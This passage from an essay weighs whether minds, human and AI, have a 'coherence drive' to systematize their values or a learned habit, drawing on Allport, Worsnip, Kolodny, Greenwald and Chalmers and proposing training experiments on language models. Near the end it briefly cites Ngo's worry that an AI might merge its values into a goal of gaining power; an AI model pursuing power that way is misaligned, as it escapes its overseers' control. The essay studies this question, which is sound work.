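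The earlier experiments suggest several controls. Principled answers should be no longer than other answers, and should vary in style, so that models can't be rewarded for learning a surface feature. Researchers should also check, as Domingues and colleagues did, that training hasn't made the models less capable. Another group of models could be rewarded for making exceptions, to show whether models learn to look for principles or just to settle clashes somehow. Each group would need perhaps 10 separately trained copies. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and asking one copy even 10,000 questions would still test only one training run.

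Some results would still be hard to interpret, because a language model's original training text contains a great deal of moral philosophy and many people criticizing one another for hypocrisy. If models that weren't rewarded for systematizing still gave something up to resolve conflicts among their values, they might only be imitating people. Researchers could remove such text and train a model from scratch, but it would be hard to find it all, and a model small enough to train this way might not be able to reason about its values.

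Rewarding models for systematizing their values in a single domain might also make them do it in every domain, either because the habit transferred very widely or because the rewards strengthened a weak drive. If the models returned to the level of the unrewarded group after the rewards stopped, that would make a habit more likely. If they didn't, the question would remain open, because a habit can also fade slowly.

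Even a clear result from AI models might not apply to people. If this kind of training produced no coherence drive in any model, evolution could still have produced one in people.

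## How much of the dispute is about words?

Suppose someone runs the training experiment, and the models rewarded for systematizing in 10 domains keep doing it in all the others long after the rewards stop. One researcher concludes that these models now have a coherence drive. Another says they have a learned habit that has spread. The two might agree about everything the models have done and will do, and about how training made them that way. They would then seem to disagree only about what to call the result.

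In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Other disputes are only partly verbal, and there are several reasons to suspect that the one about systematizing is among them.

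### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can outlive the need that produced it. A young man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A workman who once needed his employer's praise can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work loses him money. Allport calls the remaining bond between such a motive and its origin "historical, not functional", meaning that the original need explains how the motive arose but no longer sustains it.

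The woman with the novelist friend may likewise have started looking for principles to please a teacher, but now look for them because she cares about having them. "She has a drive" and "she learned it" could then both be true, since the first describes what moves her today and the second how she came to be that way.

The two camps sometimes answer different questions. Ngo mainly wants to know what a capable mind will do to its values when it reflects, which depends on the motives it has at the time. Sotala's suggestion that modern Westerners picked up the habit of systematizing values from science is about origins, and it could be true of people who behave exactly as Ngo expects. The definition of a coherence drive is also ambiguous. It is a motive that operates whether or not systematizing has been rewarded before, which could mean that it extends to subjects where systematizing never brought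 a reward, or that it would have developed without any rewards. A habit that spreads widely enough fits the first meaning but not the second.

The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of Allport's idea. He argued that if habits could turn into motives, the most practiced habits should become the strongest motives, yet people dress themselves every day without feeling driven to do it. Allport replied that only an unfinished skill can become a motive. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver is eager to drive, but the eagerness goes once the skill is automatic. Scholarship and craftsmanship can motivate someone for a lifetime because nobody ever perfects them.

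By that reasoning, systematizing is a good candidate for an independent motive, since new clashes between values keep coming up. But the motive should weaken in people who believe they have finished systematizing their values. A utilitarian who is satisfied with the theory should feel less pull toward moral theory than someone still looking for a principle.

Allport's evidence is mostly everyday examples, and he may have overlooked rewards that continued. The banker, for example, might enjoy telling his colleagues about storms. Allport also cites rats that learned a long route to a goal and kept using it after learning a shorter one, but only for a time. A slowly fading habit would produce the same behavior.

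Even if he is right, the origin of a motive is still a question of fact rather than words. If the woman learned her motive from a teacher, people who had no such teacher may lack it, and a different education might have prevented it. So two theorists who agree completely about her can still make different predictions about everyone else. Allport mentions that the economist Thorstein Veblen considered workmanship an instinct. If Allport is right, Veblen made a factual mistake, because an instinct should also appear in people who never learned a trade.

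### Coherence as part of having attitudes

Some coherence may come with having beliefs, preferences and intentions at all. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret other people without assuming that they are rational. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, gives the example of Tim, who intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge. We conclude that Tim believes there is beer in the fridge, which follows only if his beliefs and intentions fit together. Otherwise, he might equally well believe that the fridge is empty and the only beer is in the garage. If nothing a person did fitted any set of beliefs and aims, we would have no grounds for saying that she had any.

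Worsnip uses this to define incoherence. A set of attitudes is incoherent if part of what it is to have them is to be disposed to give up at least one when all of them are fully transparent. Attitudes are transparent to someone who knows and consciously acknowledges, without self-deception, that she has them.

Worsnip's example is a philosopher planning a Saturday. The philosopher would rather work on an article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because the article matters and he can write it in his pajamas. He would rather volunteer than watch television, because watching television seems callous by comparison. But he is tired, so he would rather watch television than work on the article. He can keep all three preferences as long as he thinks about only two options at a time. If he announced all three together, it would sound like a joke. If he saw clearly that they formed a circle and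 felt no pressure to change any of them, Worsnip would say that they weren't his preferences all things considered, only desires that each counted for something.

On this view, nobody needs an experiment to show that people have some tendency to remove incoherence, because anyone without it wouldn't have preferences. Worsnip accepts this, and says his claims are about how to interpret what we observe and don't predict any particular observation. A defender of the coherence drive could therefore establish that it exists without an experiment, but only in a very weak form.

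The tendency that Worsnip describes is too limited to explain systematizing, because it would lead the woman to a decision about the novel but not to a principle. She couldn't openly intend both to tell her friend what she thinks of the novel and to hide it from him, so she has to drop one of those intentions before she speaks. But she can keep both values for the rest of her life. She can say, "I care about honesty and kindness, and today I can't satisfy both," and nobody will think she is joking.

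Worsnip also allows that the disposition can be weak. Someone may believe that she ought to give most of her earnings to charity and have no intention of doing it. He regards this as somewhat incoherent, though people do it knowingly. Experiments still have to settle how strong the tendency is, how far it reaches beyond the minimum, and how much people will give up to follow it. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants didn't correct their violations of transitivity even after seeing them on the screen. Worsnip could say that these people hadn't fully taken in the conflict, or that their choices didn't express real preferences. Either reply would protect the minimal claim, but we still wouldn't know how hard people will work to remove a conflict they do understand.

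Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models had fewer cycles in their choices. But if a weak model answers almost at random, Davidson's argument suggests that it has no preferences, rather than incoherent ones. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may then be that it makes more sense to say that the more capable models have preferences at all.

Some philosophers reject these arguments. In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink objects that Worsnip's definition can't be used to assess every combination of attitudes and that it would count a person as incoherent for having a single attitude. Davidson's critics have imagined a community whose members hold many contradictory beliefs and argued that we could still understand them. If these critics are right, we need evidence to show that even the minimal tendency exists.

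### Responding to reasons one at a time

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any disposition toward coherence as such. He thinks there are only reasons for and against particular attitudes, and that people who follow those reasons will generally have attitudes that fit together. Suppose a man looks out of the window and sees rain. The sight gives him a reason to believe that it is raining and a reason not to believe that it is dry, so his beliefs end up consistent without his trying to make them so.

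The woman might deal with the novel in the same way. She has reason to be candid because her friend is about to send it to publishers, but he is nervous, so she tells him gently what to fix. An observer might admire how well her values fit together, but she is thinking about her friend and his book.

As Daoust (2023) explains, Kolodny holds that people deliberating well should attend only to their reasons and evidence, not to coherence. Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* takes a similar view, treating rationality as responding correctly to reasons. Worsnip replies that coherence limits which conclusions a person should consider. On this view, the philosopher planning his Saturday doesn't have to make coherence a goal, but he should rule out the circle of three preferences.

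This exchange is about how people should think, but for the dispute over systematizing, it matters more whether Kolodny has described how they do think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes the response that would fit a person's other attitudes from the response she has reason to make. In Worsnip's story about Tim, the two can differ. Perhaps Tim ought to be at a child support hearing, and his belief about the beer may rest on a vague memory. He would then be responding badly to his reasons, yet his belief and his intention would still fit together. If coherence came only from responding well to reasons, we would expect people who respond badly to be incoherent more often than they seem to be.

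A defender of Kolodny can answer that Tim is responding to what he thinks are his reasons. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to distinguish from one based on a disposition toward coherence, because what people think are reasons depends on their other attitudes.

A better test would show people only that their judgments clash. Suppose the woman discovers that two of her past judgments conflict but learns nothing new about either case. If she responds only to reasons that concern each case, she should leave both judgments alone. The test wouldn't work for beliefs, because a contradiction proves that at least one belief is false, which gives anyone a reason to look again. It is less clear that a clash between values proves anything, since caring about honesty isn't a mistake just because she also cares about kindness.

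She might still treat the clash as a sign of error, as Dai suggested people do with intuitions that don't fit a pattern. She would then be responding to what she takes to be a reason, and she may have learned to see it as one in geometry or science lessons. Researchers could ask people who revise their values whether they think they had been wrong before or only wanted their values to agree, though they may not know. This part of the disagreement is therefore mostly about facts. It becomes verbal only if someone uses "disposition toward coherence" for any process that reliably ends in coherent attitudes, since Kolodny doesn't deny that people often end up with such attitudes.

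### Theories that fit any result

A dispute about facts can also go on indefinitely if each side can adjust its theory to fit any result. Greenwald made this complaint in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (1975) about the long argument between Festinger's dissonance theory and Bem's view that people infer their attitudes from their behavior.

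In the early 1970s, two teams tried to decide between the theories. They got students to agree to write essays against student control of the curriculum, and made some of them think about their original opinions or reminded them of what they had said earlier. Both teams reasoned that a reminder would make the conflict between opinion and essay more noticeable, so Festinger's dissonance theory predicted more attitude change. Bem's theory predicted less, because students with a clear view in mind would have less need to infer one from the essay. One team's results favored Bem and the other's favored Festinger.

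Greenwald showed that each theory could just as easily support the opposite prediction. According to dissonance theory, people are less likely to change attitudes they are committed to, and a reminder might strengthen their commitment. According to Bem's theory, an essay could be especially revealing if it went against a view the student clearly remembered holding. Greenwald compares this to seeing a priest long known for opposing abortion legislation carry a sign in favor of abortion. An observer may conclude that the priest's new conviction is stronger than that of an ordinary demonstrator with the same sign.

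Greenwald blamed the loose connection between each theory's concepts and the procedures meant to test them. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer as an event that makes the response before it more likely. If food fails to do this for some animal, Skinner's theory isn't wrong, because the food simply wasn't a reinforcer. His contemporary Clark Hull made a claim that was easier to refute, that habits grow stronger only when something reduces a biological need. Animals then learned to work for saccharin, which has no food value. Some psychologists defended Hull by supposing that saccharin met an undetected need, which made his theory as hard to refute as Skinner's. Greenwald thought dissonance theory had become hard to refute in a similar way. He recalls that in the early 1960s, anyone planning a dissonance experiment was well advised to ask one of the theory's leading spokesmen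 whether the procedure would produce dissonance.

Both accounts of systematizing have this weakness. A believer in the drive can attribute any clash the woman ignores to a stronger motive, and a believer in the habit can attribute any clash she resolves to wide transfer. Each side could make its theory easier to refute by committing to predictions, for example before anyone ran the training experiment. Believers in the drive could name the smallest share of clashes that untrained models must resolve even when they have to give something up, and believers in the habit could say how far the effect of rewards in one domain will spread to others.

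Greenwald made an exception for bodily effects, where he thought results might count clearly against dissonance theory. Two years later, in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper relied on arousal to settle the argument differently. They proposed that Bem's theory holds when people argue for a position they find acceptable but don't prefer, and dissonance theory holds when they argue for one they reject. A student who wants fees frozen might tolerate a rise of 1% but reject a rise of 50%. On this proposal, she would infer her attitude from what she had done if she argued for the 1% rise, but would feel dissonance if she argued for the 50% rise.

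To test this, Fazio and colleagues gave some participants something else to blame for any tension, as in the pill experiment. Among people who had endorsed a position they rejected, those with something else to blame changed their attitudes no more than those who had little choice about endorsing it. People who had endorsed a position they found acceptable changed their attitudes even when they had something else to blame. We would expect this if only the rejected positions made people tense.

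The result depends on comparing people who had more freedom to refuse with people who had less, and the 2024 replication found that this freedom had almost no effect on attitudes. The experiment may therefore not hold up, but it still shows how theories that seem to explain the same results can be told apart once someone specifies where each applies. Similarly, a coherence drive might explain how people respond to clashes between their deepest values, and learned habits might explain how they respond to other clashes. To test this, researchers would have to decide which clashes belong in which group before they saw how people responded. Otherwise, either side could move the boundary to fit the results.

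### Banning the words

Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about words. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state something they still disagree about. If they can, and if settling that point would help settle the original dispute, the dispute wasn't only about words. For example, astronomers who stop using the word "planet" may find that they no longer disagree about Pluto, but philosophers who stop using the phrase "free will" may still disagree about whether people can be morally responsible if earlier events determine every choice.

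If the parties find no disagreement they can state without the disputed word, their dispute was probably verbal. Chalmers allows an exception when the language has no other words for what they disagree about. People whose only moral word was "good" would still have moral disagreements, but they couldn't state them without that word.

Applying the test to systematizing means banning "drive" and "heuristic", along with words such as "instinct", "urge" and "habit" that would restart the same argument. The table lists what the two sides could still disagree about.

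| Remaining question | Kind of question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: when people notice a clash between their values, do they try to remove it whatever the subject? | Empirical | Clashes on subjects far from any where systematizing brought rewards |
| Dependence on history: would they do so if systematizing had never brought them rewards? | Empirical | People or models whose past rewards are known |
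| Persistence: do they continue after the rewards stop? | Empirical, once both sides agree on what counts as a reward | Repeated tests over a long period without rewards |
| Power: how much of their other values will they give up? | Empirical | Raising the cost of resolving a clash |
| Does having attitudes at all require some tendency to remove incoherence? | Conceptual | An account of what beliefs, preferences and intentions are |
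| Is the pleasure of a tidy argument a reward? | Conceptual | A decision about how to use the word "reward" |
| If people learned to remove clashes on every subject, never stop and will sacrifice other values to do it, do they have a drive? | Empty | Nothing, once the other answers are known |

Whether the woman's enjoyment counts as a reward affects what her persistence shows. If it does, she was still being rewarded after her teacher's praise ended, so her behavior can't show whether she would continue without rewards. If it doesn't, she has already continued without them. The two sides can avoid this argument by asking separately what happens when the praise stops and what happens when the enjoyment stops.

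Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions, one for each meaning. Let drive-1 be a motive that now operates on every subject, and drive-2 a motive that would have developed without any rewards for systematizing. The wide habit in the learning model is close to drive-1 but isn't drive-2. An inborn wish to reconcile only one's moral values would be drive-2 but not drive-1. Evidence that people have one of these drives therefore doesn't show that they have the other. Ngo's worry that an AI might merge its values into a goal of gaining power depends mainly on how broad and strong the motive is, but a developer who wants to prevent this also needs to know how it developed.

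Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it, because people can disagree about the same sentence over the facts or over what its words mean. Ngo and Ruthenis disagree about how strongly people prefer simplicity, and they would still disagree if neither used the word "drive". Ngo and Sotala might agree about how educated Westerners behave but make different predictions about people who never studied science. The two researchers with the trained models agree about breadth, history, persistence and power, so they are arguing only about a word.

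*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it implies that careful people have been arguing about nothing. Nobody could show that the whole dispute over systematizing is merely verbal while four empirical questions remain open.

Even the empty question may have practical consequences. Chalmers notes that words such as "torture" influence people's attitudes through their associations, whatever distinctions philosophers draw. "Drive" suggests something inborn and hard to stop, so a developer who reads that AI systems have a coherence drive might assume that no training could prevent it. If she reads that they have a habit, she might expect it to wear off. She would have no good reason for either conclusion, because an inborn motive can be weak and a learned one can last long after it has stopped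 bringing any reward, as with Allport's workman.
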